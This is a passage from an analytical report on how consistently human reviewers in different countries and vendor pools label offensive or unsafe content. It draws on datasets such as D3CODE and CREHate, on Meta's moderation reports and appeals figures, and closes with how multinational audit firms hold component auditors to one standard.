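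Two groups of three can trigger the flag by chance even if the two quadrants don't differ at all. This happens 22% of the time if half the people in each quadrant would call the item unsafe, and 11% of the time if a fifth would. Larger groups solve the problem for lopsided items but not for evenly divided ones, because the two samples can still land on opposite sides of 50%. Even very large groups trigger the flag about 30% of the time on evenly divided items. The published rates do not subtract these chance flags.

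The stricter cutoff is a partial remedy. With two groups of three, an item reaches 0.7 only if everyone in one group gives one answer and everyone in the other gives the opposite, which happens by chance for about 3% of evenly divided items. The most convincing dataset is DICES-990, in which people in the United States and India rated chatbot conversations. It has about 52 ratings per item, and 7.5% of its items pass the stricter cutoff. In the dataset with the most ratings per item, about 740, the procedure flagged only two of 66 items, even at the looser cutoff.

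Some of the flagged items also reflect general strictness. Because any rating above "completely safe" counts as unsafe, a group that habitually rates one step higher will be the only one to object to many items. In DICES-990, reviewers from the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant were the only ones to object to 107 of the 130 flagged items. In D3CODE, the same quadrant was the only one to object to 289 of the 485 flagged comments, and it judged about 60% of comments unsafe overall, compared with 48% for the secular, self-expressive quadrant. But the secular, self-expressive quadrant was the only one to object to another 126 of D3CODE's comments. A uniform difference in strictness cannot produce flags in both directions, although noise can.

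In one of those comments, the writer asks, with some exasperation, when the Roman Catholic Church will wise up. All five reviewers from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. If five objections had fallen at random among those 13 people, the chance of all five coming from the traditional group would be 1 in 1,287. This would be strong evidence that the two groups differ on this comment if it had been chosen in advance, but the evidence is weaker because the comment was picked from more than 4,000.

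### How small averages hide large disagreements

Reviewers from different cultures can give nearly the same ratings on average and still disagree sharply about particular items. Suppose two pools rate 100 comments on a five-point scale and agree on 90 of them. Pool A rates five of the remaining comments two points higher on average than Pool B does, and Pool B rates the other five two points higher on average than Pool A does. The pools then have identical overall averages, and a multilevel model with a single term for each pool would show no difference between them.

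The ten disputed comments would appear only in the model's remainder, where they would add 0.1 to the variance. That would be about 5% of the total variance of the ratings in D3CODE, which is about 2. But the choice of reviewer pool could decide whether those ten comments stay up.

The remainder is the largest part of D3CODE's variance, at 1.11, compared with 0.43 for reviewers' personal strictness and 0.22 for differences between comments on the same topic. It combines disagreement between pools over particular comments with everything else that makes one person's rating of one comment unpredictable, so the 4.6% does not measure how often cultures rank items differently.

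### The same comments in eight regions

Davani and colleagues built D3CODE to elicit disagreement. They took its 4,554 comments from two older datasets that human raters had scored for toxicity. For half of D3CODE, they favored comments that had most divided those raters. Another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% express a moral sentiment.

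Agreement was therefore very low in every region. For each region, the table shows chance-corrected agreement among its reviewers and between them and all other reviewers, then how often they chose "I do not understand this message".

| Region | Within region | With other regions | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 2% |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 6% |
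| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 6% |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 6% |
| India and Singapore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4% |
| China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2% |

In most regions, people agreed slightly more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio of agreement within the region to agreement with outsiders was significantly above 1 in Sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe, after a correction for the number of tests. In the regions in the last two rows of the table, people were no more likely to agree with someone from their own region than with someone from elsewhere. Both of these regions combine very different countries, so the low figures may be due more to how the researchers drew the regions than to the people in them.

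Regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups. Davani and colleagues took each region's majority verdict on a comment and calculated the standard deviation across regions. It averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for comments they had picked for being divisive, and 0.31 for comments with a moral sentiment. A company that wants to know where its offices disagree should therefore look first at content about religion, gender and sexuality.

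D3CODE is informative about the hard cases, but none of this measures the rate of disagreement in ordinary moderation work, where hateful posts are rare and reviewers would presumably agree on most of the rest.

### Five countries with a common language

People who share a language also disagree, so language can't explain all of the differences. For the CREHate dataset, described in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected labels for 1,580 English posts from people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people in each country labeled each post as hateful or not, and the majority decided the country's label.

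All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, four countries agreed and one dissented, and the remaining 18% or so split three to two. Any given pair of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average. Agreement was highest between Australia and Britain, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%.

To see how much of this disagreement was due to nationality, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two groups of five at random, and compared the groups' majority labels. They repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, compared with 21% for the average pair of countries. Most of the apparent national disagreement therefore comes from using only five people's labels to decide each majority.

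Nationality clearly mattered for some pairs. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was seven points lower than between the random groups, a gap far larger than chance would explain, while agreement between Australia and Britain was almost three points higher. The comparison probably understates the role of nationality a little, because the random groups also mixed countries. Comparing two groups from the same country would give a cleaner baseline, but would require ten reviewers per country for each post.

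Agreement was lower on posts with local content. Lee and colleagues took 980 posts from an older collection with a North American slant and gathered another 600 from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, using words that residents supplied. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the older posts and 76.2% of the new ones. One Singaporean post complains that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. Most Australian and British reviewers called it hateful, but most Singaporean reviewers did not.

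### Labels that have nothing to do with safety

People in different countries also disagree on questions with much less moral content. In *Auditing Cross-Cultural Consistency of Human-Annotated Labels for Recommendation Systems*, Pang, Cenatempo and colleagues (2023) asked 5,174 Xbox players in 16 countries which of 28 labels, such as "action" or "cozy", applied to popular video games they had recently played. Because American men dominated the sample, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how a representative group of players in each country would have answered.

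An estimated 59% of American players but fewer than 39% of Korean players would call one action game highly replayable. A majority vote would therefore give the game that label in the United States but not in Korea. Replayability is not a moral question, so differences in moral values are unlikely to explain the gap. Players in the two countries may want different things from a game, or the Korean phrase may not mean quite the same as the English one.

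Pang and colleagues classed 55 of 280 combinations of game and label (about 20%) as inconsistent, meaning that the countries' estimates had a standard deviation above five percentage points and fell on both sides of 50%. A label that roughly half of players would apply easily meets these criteria, because a small difference between countries is enough to reverse the majority. The 20% therefore includes many labels on which opinion may differ only modestly. It is still useful to a company that uses majority votes, because it shows how often the choice of country can change the result.

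### Moral values

The best-studied explanation for differences in ratings of offensiveness is that people have different moral concerns. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) uses evidence from the same people as D3CODE. After rating comments, they answered a 36-statement questionnaire about six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. One statement about care is that everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard.

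The researchers then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the regional difference in ratings is explained by differences in moral concerns. If region affects ratings through moral concerns, then concerns should differ between regions, and people with stronger concerns should give different ratings even when they come from the same region. Concerns about care and purity in particular accounted for part of the regional difference. An individual's own concerns also had a larger effect on the ratings than the typical concerns of their country, which is consistent with the large differences between individuals in D3CODE.

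This is good evidence that moral concerns are involved, but it does not show that they cause the ratings. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to value purity, so something else, such as religious upbringing, could shape both the answers and the ratings. The order of the tasks is also a problem, because judging 40 comments for offensiveness may change how a person then answers questions about care and purity.

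Reviewers with similar morals also did not reliably make similar judgments, so a company could not make its reviewers consistent just by hiring people with matching moral profiles. When Davani and colleagues sorted D3CODE's reviewers into six clusters by their answers to a moral questionnaire, agreement within the clusters ranged from 0.07 to 0.18. Members of the most cohesive cluster agreed with each other more than reviewers within any region did, but members of another cluster agreed less with each other than with reviewers outside it.

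### Understanding the content

A reviewer who misses a joke or doesn't know a slur can't judge it well. All the comments in D3CODE were in English, and all the reviewers reported a high level of English. Reviewers in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said most often that they did not understand a comment, at 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia, even though people in mostly English-speaking regions might be expected to have the least trouble.

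People probably differ in how readily they admit to being puzzled, since it is hard to believe that reviewers in Vietnam understood American political comments three times as reliably as reviewers in Canada. If so, some reviewers guessed, and their guesses went into the data as opinions. D3CODE has no comprehension test that could confirm this. Davani and colleagues removed the "I do not understand" answers from their main analyses, but this excludes only the confusion that reviewers admitted to.

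CREHate gives more direct hints about why reviewers disagree. One of its posts is a racist joke that works only for readers who associate Harlem with Black Americans. It was labeled hateful in four countries but not in South Africa. Two of the researchers read 400 posts on which countries had disagreed and coded the likely reason for each. They attributed 44.3% to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal bias on a divisive topic or different attitudes to swearing. A smaller share lacked necessary context, a problem more common among the local posts.

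These reasons are the researchers' guesses, since no reviewer explained why they had chosen a label. The two coders agreed only moderately before discussing their differences, with a kappa of 0.56. The categories also overlap. For example, a reader in Singapore who takes a sarcastic British post literally has misunderstood it, but the coders would probably list the case under ambiguity.

Pang and colleagues mention an American company that audited Google's GoEmotions, a collection of English comments labeled with emotions. The company put the error rate at 30% and blamed a cultural gap, because the labelers were English speakers in India and the comments were full of American usage. Calling these labels errors assumes that the American reading is correct. That seems fair when the question is what an American commenter felt, but it would be much less fair if the question were whether a comment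 is offensive.

Translation is another possible source of misunderstanding. In the Xbox survey, native speakers translated the questions and checked them by translating them back into English. Some bilingual players also answered in English, so Pang and colleagues could compare people from the same country who had read the labels in different languages. They concluded that both culture and translation contributed to the inconsistencies. But the bilingual players were volunteers in an Xbox community program and may have differed from other players in ways other than the language they read.

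### Definitions

In D3CODE, regional differences between reviewers were statistically significant whether or not the reviewers had a shared definition of offensive language. To test whether reviewers disagreed because they understood "offensive" differently, half were given a note that defined extremely offensive language as profane, rude or vulgar language meant to insult a person or group. The others relied on their own understanding.

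That rules out a missing definition as the only reason regions differ. The definition could still have narrowed the differences, since two differences can both be significant but differ in size. The note was also weak, because it described only the top of a five-point scale and left each reviewer to decide what counts as rude or vulgar, which is where one would expect cultures to disagree.

All of CREHate's annotators read definitions and examples of hateful and acceptable posts before starting, but their labels still differed by country. Within-country agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which is interpreted like kappa), ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues and might work better than a short definition, but none of these studies tested them on people in several countries.

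### Recruitment, pay and quality checks

Apparent differences between countries may be due to how the reviewers were recruited. In CREHate, Lee and colleagues recruited Australians, Britons and South Africans through Prolific, Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and Singaporeans through Tictag. The two pairs of countries that agreed least both include Singapore. Singaporean reviewers may have a distinctive idea of hate speech, or Tictag may attract a different sort of worker, and the study can't separate these explanations. Comparing South Africa with Britain avoids this problem because both groups came from the same platform.

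*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) found different levels of agreement in two reviewer pools from the same country. It tests how AI models handle the laws and customs of six Asian countries, and three local reviewers rate each answer for safety and cultural appropriateness. In Korea, reviewers from an outside vendor rated the answers to English prompts and agreed closely, with an alpha above 0.9. Korean researchers who had helped create the project rated the answers to Korean prompts and agreed much less, with an alpha of about 0.5. The gap could come from the language of the prompts or from the reviewers, since both differed. Nationality can't be the reason, because all the reviewers were native speakers.

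Alpha ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in Bangladesh and Singapore and from 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Each country's reviewers judged answers to that country's own prompts, and fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped, so the gap may partly reflect easier prompts rather than more united reviewers. Wong and colleagues warn about unusually high agreement, so perfect or near-perfect agreement on cultural appropriateness is also a reason to check how independently people worked. Parrish and colleagues used volunteers in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Taiwan and vendors in India and Singapore. Both groups include high and low figures, so payment alone does not explain the pattern.

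Careless or unskilled work can also make groups look different when they aren't. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* describes an audit in India that checked speech recognition software against human transcripts. With transcripts from the kind of annotators that AI firms typically hire there, the software appeared to perform differently for urban and rural speakers. After an expensive cleaning of the transcripts, the difference disappeared. The audit compared groups of speakers rather than pools of reviewers, but the same problem would arise with reviewers, because an office that makes more mistakes than another will seem to apply a different standard.

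Researchers use checks to screen out people who click at random. Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each person's work and removed everyone who failed even one. This may also have removed a few people who sincerely objected to a comment the researchers considered harmless, and such people could be more common in some regions. The published results cover only the people who passed, so they do not show how the filter affected the regional differences.

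The effect of pay is even less settled. The D3CODE team paid above the market rate and followed each country's minimum wage rules, so pay varied with country and its effect can't be separated from that of country. Measuring it would require offering reviewers in the same country different amounts for the same task.

Money can also distort the record of where reviewers come from. Saakyan and colleagues point out that people with several nationalities may report the one that earns the most on a platform. In the study of AI-generated images, cultural zone predicted ratings when the researchers assigned it by country of birth, but not when they assigned it by nationality. That fits with such misreporting, although nationality might also be a poorer guide to upbringing than country of birth.

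### The reviewer's state

Fatigue, mood and the order of the items may also affect ratings. These mostly create reviewer noise, but they could also separate pools if, for instance, one office works longer shifts or handles more disturbing material. One of the vendors for Pluralis limits screen time, schedules breaks and rotates tasks to protect its workers' health. Parrish and colleagues do not report whether these measures change the ratings.

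The labeling studies can't settle the question, because they compare different people rather than the same person at different times. D3CODE's reviewers took a median of 13 minutes to rate their 40 comments, so the results are a poor basis for predicting how reviewers judge in the seventh hour of a shift. A proper test would give the same reviewers in several offices the same items early and late in their working day, and check whether disagreement between offices grows.

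## How consistent is human review on global platforms?

Social media companies employ thousands of reviewers in many countries. Their public reports give staffing numbers and counts of reversed decisions, but not how often two offices would make the same decision about the same post. In interviews, reviewers say they often have to judge posts in dialects or from countries they do not know.

### How Meta organizes its reviewers

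Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes more about its human review than most platforms do. Meta (2022) described over 15,000 reviewers, employed by partner companies, working at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. By mid-2025 they worked in over 80 languages, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires.

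Software makes most removals. In the first half of 2025, it removed 81% of the 23.8 million posts and other items that Meta took down from Facebook in the EU. It also selects posts for people to review, giving priority to those that are severe, spreading fast or likely to break a rule. The other posts people review come from users' reports.

When judging a post requires knowing its language, the system sends it to someone who reads that language. For example, a Tagalog post reported in the middle of the night in the Philippines goes to a Tagalog speaker there or in another time zone. Reviewers can usually judge nudity without translation, so a worldwide pool of about 4,600 reviewers handles it wherever it comes from.

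Meta also routes posts to reviewers by culture and subject. It says it hires Spanish speakers from Mexico rather than Spain to review posts from Mexico, because slurs and local references differ. Posts that need context, such as possible bullying, go to teams that know the subject as well as the language, according to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024). Those teams can escalate hard cases to specialists in operations or policy.

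Meta checks this work by re-reviewing random samples of human and automated decisions and comparing them with the outcomes it expects under its policies. The errors this audit can find depend on who does the second review. A colleague from the same office will catch slips, but if the whole office reads a rule too broadly, that colleague probably does too and will mark the decision as correct. Meta does not say who re-reviews the samples, and its reports do not include results by site.

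Reviewers' standards can also shift over time. Meta estimates how common violations are from samples of posts that reviewers label. In late 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to improved reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labeled the samples. These changes therefore raised the estimate by about half, even though Meta considers this subject simple enough for reviewers anywhere in the world. Two sites with different trainers could plausibly come to differ by as much, though Meta has published nothing to confirm this.

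### From a decision to an automated filter

A reviewer who removes a Facebook post also labels which policy it broke, and Meta uses these labels to train its classifiers. Reviewers' decisions also feed a list of known violations, and software typically removes anything identical or nearly identical to an item on the list. One odd label has little effect on a classifier that learns from thousands of decisions, but one wrong entry on the list can lead the software to remove every copy of a harmless picture.

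Errors that a whole language pool shares are harder to get rid of. Suppose most reviewers of one language mistake a common religious phrase for praise of terrorism. Meta's checks could then fail one after another:

1. The reviewers remove posts that contain the phrase, and their decisions become training labels.
2. Before launching a new classifier, Meta runs it without letting it act, and reviewers assess what it would have done. Reviewers who share the misunderstanding find nothing wrong.
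3. After the launch, Meta monitors how often users appeal and win. If the same pool decides the appeals, few users win and the figures look normal.
4. If the figures do look odd, Meta may send a sample of the classifier's recent results to human labelers, who may come from the same pool again.

Reviewers from another site could break this chain at any step. Meta describes the checks but doesn't say who performs them, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

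Content creators in North Africa noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" (God is the greatest), which people there commonly use in prayer and to express joy. Elswah (2024) reports the case in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. A researcher at a social media company suggested to her that nobody present when the company trained its models had been able to object. If so, the development team was as much at fault as the labelers, but the study does not trace the cause.

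Missed violations can also persist because reviewers see only the posts that software selects or users report. If a filter overlooks a new slur and nobody reports it, no reviewer labels it, and the next version of the filter is trained without labeled examples of it.

### What the published error figures measure

Meta estimates that about one in ten of its removals is a mistake. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures leave out violations that stayed up, so a company that removed only the most blatant posts would score close to 100%. They also combine decisions by people and software across all languages, and Meta itself judges which removals were correct.

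Counts of reversed decisions are more detailed, but they don't show how many decisions were wrong. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users in the EU filed 2.25 million complaints about removed content, and Meta restored 786,000 items. That is 35% of the complaints but only 3% of all removals. These percentages are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals. If one removal in ten was also wrong in the EU, complaints led Meta to correct only about a third of its mistakes.

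Meta cautions that not every restored item was removed by mistake and that not every mistake leads to a restoration. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and 100 of the removals in each language are mistakes. Speakers of the first language challenge 60 of the mistakes, and reviewers restore 50 of those posts. Speakers of the second challenge 20, and reviewers restore 10. The company reverses 5% of its removals in the first language and 1% in the second, so it looks five times as accurate in the second, although it made the same number of mistakes there and corrected fewer.

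Reversals also vary with the type of rule and how much of the work was automated. The table shows both breakdowns for Facebook in the EU.

| Reason for removal | Share of removals by software | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
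| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |

Appeals against removals under the bullying and violence rules seldom succeeded, and people made most of those removals. People may make fewer mistakes than software, or the second reviewer may read the rule the same way the first one did. The figures fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for consistency between reviewer pools.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between EU users and platforms, is closer to a second pool of reviewers. It checks whether a platform's decision followed the platform's own policies, with reference to human rights. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, says that staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases where they could review the content. People bring only the decisions they object to, so this figure isn't the error rate for all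 platform decisions.

In disputes about hate speech, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 70% of platforms' decisions to leave a post up and 45% of their decisions to take one down, though the 45% figure comes from only 77 cases. If it was right, making the platforms uniformly stricter or more lenient would fix some of these decisions but make others worse.

How often complaints succeed depends heavily on who complains and who decides. When people complained to Meta that it had left up a Facebook post they had reported, Meta removed the post about 10% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe sided with 63% of the people who brought it disputes about content that platforms had left up. People who go to an outside body probably have stronger cases on average, and that body may also be stricter.

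The complaint procedure can also affect the number of reversals. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging decisions fell short of the law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta has since committed to making complaints easier (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). If more users then complain, reversals could rise without any change in how reviewers judge.

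### Fewer people and weaker tools

Meta does not publish accuracy figures for human reviewers by language. The nearest substitute is its "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated removals that it later reversed. For selected languages, the table shows this rate for Facebook in the first half of 2025 and the number of reviewers, who cover both Facebook and Instagram.

| Language | Reviewers | Automated removals later reversed |
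|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Romanian | 84 | 6.0% |
| Slovenian | 13 | 5.9% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Languages with more reviewers tend to have higher reversal rates, the opposite of what one would expect if the rate measured error. Across all 24 official EU languages, the rank correlation between reviewer numbers and reversal rates is about 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the languages in the same order. More reviewers may find and undo more mistakes. Speakers of large languages may also complain more, or Meta may set its filters to act more aggressively in those languages.

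The staffing column is easier to interpret. Slovenia has 1.2 million Facebook users and Latvia has 1.1 million, yet Meta lists 13 reviewers for Slovenian and 3 for Latvian. Part of the gap may be due to people in Latvia who post in Russian, which the table leaves out. Meta has only one reviewer for Maltese, so no one else's decisions offset that person's quirks. Any filter that Meta trains specifically on Maltese decisions could reproduce those quirks, although some of its filters work across languages.

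Other platforms have larger gaps. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares staffing with the volume of posts on six platforms. Using data from 2023 and 2024, it found that 16 million EU users of X, 14% of the total, had no moderator for their national language, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. For the same number of posts, Arabic and Spanish on X each had 7% as many moderators as English. Bulgarian had one moderator and Italian had about as many, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian.

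Some of these workforces are shrinking. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 people moderating EU content in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian and eight who handled both Croatian and Serbian. The total had fallen to 3,738 by the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Meta also plans to use less human review as it introduces newer language models.

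These numbers do not show that reviewers of different languages apply different standards. Three Latvian reviewers could follow the rules exactly as their Slovenian colleagues do and still review far fewer posts. Users in Latvia would then see more violations, and the remedy would be to hire more reviewers rather than retrain the existing ones.

Software can cause the same kind of unequal treatment. In 2019, Facebook's moderation algorithm supported only 4 of India's 22 official languages, according to Lien and Vishwanath in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*. According to an internal document they cite, algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic misclassified posts 77% of the time.

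In 2022, the consultancy BSR published a human rights review of Meta's conduct during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. It concluded that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and left up more violations in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also found that Meta may have routed Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

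### Dialects, countries and translations

Routing posts to reviewers by language works badly when one language covers many dialects. Elswah interviewed six current and former reviewers of Arabic content who had worked for outside vendors in North Africa. Reviewers for both TikTok and Meta said their employers gave them posts from anywhere in the Arab world, as if every Arabic speaker understood every dialect. Even a simple word like *qar'a* can mislead, because it means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One reviewer blamed most of the team's errors on a poor understanding of the language.

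Working quickly makes these misunderstandings more likely. A TikTok reviewer had to judge about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each, which left little time to look up an unfamiliar expression. The vendors that label training data also commonly assign any Arabic speaker to any dialect, so the same misunderstandings can enter the filters through that data.

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, found similar routing in three other languages:

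- Vendors for Kiswahili hire mostly in the country where they are based, mainly to avoid visa rules. Kenyans therefore do most of the work, including on posts from Tanzania.
- Reviewers of Quechua, a group of Andean languages that can differ greatly from each other, also had to judge Spanish posts from across South America.
- Reviewers in the Tamil study received posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them what the original language was.

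Interviews like these show how mistakes happen but not how often, because the researchers reached few reviewers, and those who agree to talk may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The interviews also mostly describe reviewers misunderstanding content. A Tunisian reviewer who misreads an idiom from the Gulf may apply the same standard as a reviewer in Dubai, and would change the decision after learning what the idiom means.

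There is less evidence that offices interpret the rules differently. In the clearest example from Elswah's study, experienced TikTok reviewers found the policies so unclear that they wrote their own list of interpretations for new recruits. Any office that does this creates a local version of the guidelines, which new staff may learn instead of the company's. TikTok also has different rules for different regions, so some variation between its reviewers is deliberate.

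Reviewers don't always follow local norms. Reviewers in North Africa who worked for American platforms said they had to approve images that the global policy allowed but their own culture considered immodest. A clear rule seems to have kept their decisions consistent with the company's standard even where their values differed from it.

Translating the rules can also create gaps. Former Quechua reviewers said that policies had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some harmful Quechua expressions had no Spanish equivalent, so reviewers found no rule against posts that used them and left the posts up. Even if all the reviewers had applied the rules identically, they could still have protected Quechua speakers less well than speakers of other languages.

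Most of Facebook's Mandarin reviewers work in Singapore, although much of the Mandarin content comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to a Facebook manager cited by Lien and Vishwanath. Lien and Vishwanath did not test whether these reviewers make more mistakes, and the distance alone doesn't prove that they do. They instead investigated Facebook's use of Google Translate, which they found in a leaked document and which let English speakers judge borderline posts in other languages.

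Researchers asked Americans and people in Taiwan whether each of four Mandarin posts broke platform rules. The Americans read English translations, while the people in Taiwan read the originals. One translation rendered an insult meaning roughly "go die" as "Monkey". After excluding respondents who objected to more than one harmless control post, the researchers compared 175 answers from the United States with 88 from Taiwan and found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

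The translation of that insult is useless for moderation. The survey is weaker evidence of how much translation changes decisions in general, because it used only four posts and the respondents weren't trained reviewers. The two groups also came from different countries, so Americans might have disagreed with Taiwanese respondents even if the translation had been perfect. A third group that read accurate English translations would have separated the effect of translation from the effect of country.

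### Experts on the war in Tigray

People who know a post's background well can still disagree about it. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes how researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute and several universities worked with seven journalists, activists and former moderators to study posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. The participants labeled 55 randomly chosen posts a week for four months, using a codebook based on X's policies. They disagreed about 71% of the posts at first and still disagreed about 40% after discussing them.

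The 71% figure may be less extreme than it sounds, because it counts posts rather than pairs of people. If seven people label every post and each independently departs from the usual answer 16% of the time, about 70% of posts will have at least one dissenter. The figure is therefore not comparable with the agreement between two reviewers or two countries.

The drop to 40% is more informative. Journalists were better at recognizing misinformation and activists at recognizing slurs against particular communities, so discussion let each group learn what the other knew. Missing knowledge is less likely to explain the remaining disputes, such as whether a post was dehumanizing. Agreement after discussion doesn't prove accuracy, since one participant sometimes persuaded all the others.

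In 51% of cases, the label chosen by majority vote differed from the one reached through discussion. The researchers also interviewed 15 former moderators from an outsourcing company that settled disagreements by vote. There, the larger ethnic or gender group consistently won, whether or not it was right. Two offices with the same guidelines but a different ethnic mix could therefore send opposite labels to the same classifier.

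### What outsiders cannot see

Meta's reports do not compare two offices' decisions on the same posts, show which site made a decision, or give human reviewers' accuracy in each language. Meta's reversal rates by language cover only automated removals. Reviewers could supply some of this detail, but Elswah and colleagues found that reviewers' contracts often forbid them to name the platform they work for.

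Even bodies with a legal role have trouble getting the content they are asked to judge. In 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 decisions, Appeals Centre Europe never received the content from the platform and ruled for the user by default. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. The Centre overturned 59% of the platform decisions it reviewed, and counting the default rulings as reversals would raise that rate to 88%.

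The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok give researchers inadequate access to public data, such as posts and the number of shares. Better access would help researchers find violating posts that stayed up, but they still couldn't see posts that a platform removed before they could collect the data, or learn who reviewed those posts.

The published figures also cover mainly Europe. Most of the six platforms in the staffing study gave moderator counts only for EU languages, though Meta also publishes staffing figures for Türkiye. Researchers can look up how many people review Slovenian for Meta, but they have no comparable figures for Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua, languages for which reviewers describe some of the worst routing.

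## How do multinational audits hold dispersed teams to one standard?

Accounting firms have long had to make teams in many countries apply the same rules, and their methods are better documented than those of social media companies. An audit is an independent check of a company's accounts. For a multinational, a lead auditor signs one opinion on the whole group's accounts, while component auditors in other countries examine the local units. The lead auditor is responsible for the entire opinion, including work by people they may never have met.

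Lead auditors usually can't avoid relying on component auditors. *The use and characteristics of component auditors* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reports that US auditors may do audit work themselves in only six foreign countries. Of the 3,675 US public companies studied, 37.6% had at least one component auditor. On average, those companies had 3.7 component auditors, who did 18% of the audit hours. For Monsanto, an agricultural company, Deloitte's St. Louis office signed the opinion, but five component auditors did between 20% and 45% of the work.

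Several of those five were Deloitte firms in Latin America, not branches of the St. Louis office. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, are networks of legally separate national firms that share a brand and a general method. Each national firm has its own clients, budget and local regulator. The relationship between a lead auditor and a component auditor is therefore a little like that between a social media company and an outside vendor that moderates its content.

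### From the instructions to the signature

Most of the big networks base their methods on an international standard that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) recently revised. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) applies to financial periods that began on or after December 15, 2023. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US-listed companies, adopted similar rules in June 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved them that August, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2022), and they cover fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2024.

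Suppose a firm in Chicago audits a manufacturer with factories near Warsaw and Manila. The Chicago firm first decides which units to examine. Under the international standard, its lead partner must also determine that the local auditors have the skills and time to do the work, and confirm that they will follow the rules on independence. If the partner has serious concerns about the Manila auditors, the Chicago firm has to get the evidence without them. Under the US rules, the local firm must also affirm in writing that its team has the necessary knowledge and skill. The lead partner must decide whether the Chicago firm does enough of the audit to act as lead, and a separate quality reviewer checks that decision.

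The Chicago team then sends written instructions. *How do lead auditor instructions influence component auditors' evidence collection decisions?* (Zhu and Phang, 2023) reports that, according to auditors in China, such instructions typically cover the main risks, the procedures to follow, the format of the report and the deadlines. The Warsaw team also has to send information back, because it may know of a local risk that the Chicago team does not.

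The instructions also include a materiality limit for each unit. An error is material if it is big enough to influence people who rely on the accounts, and auditors plan their tests around a somewhat lower amount called performance materiality. The IAASB requires each unit's limit to be lower than the group's because small errors can add up. If a group with nine units had a limit of €9 million and each unit had the same limit, errors totaling up to €81 million could go undetected.

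With a limit of €3 million per unit, the error in the total depends on whether the nine units' errors are related. If the errors are independent and typically €3 million each, some overstate profit and others understate it, so the typical error in the total is 3 × √9, or €9 million. As with reviewers' scores, a shared bias does not cancel out, so if all nine units overstate profit by €3 million, the total is off by €27 million.

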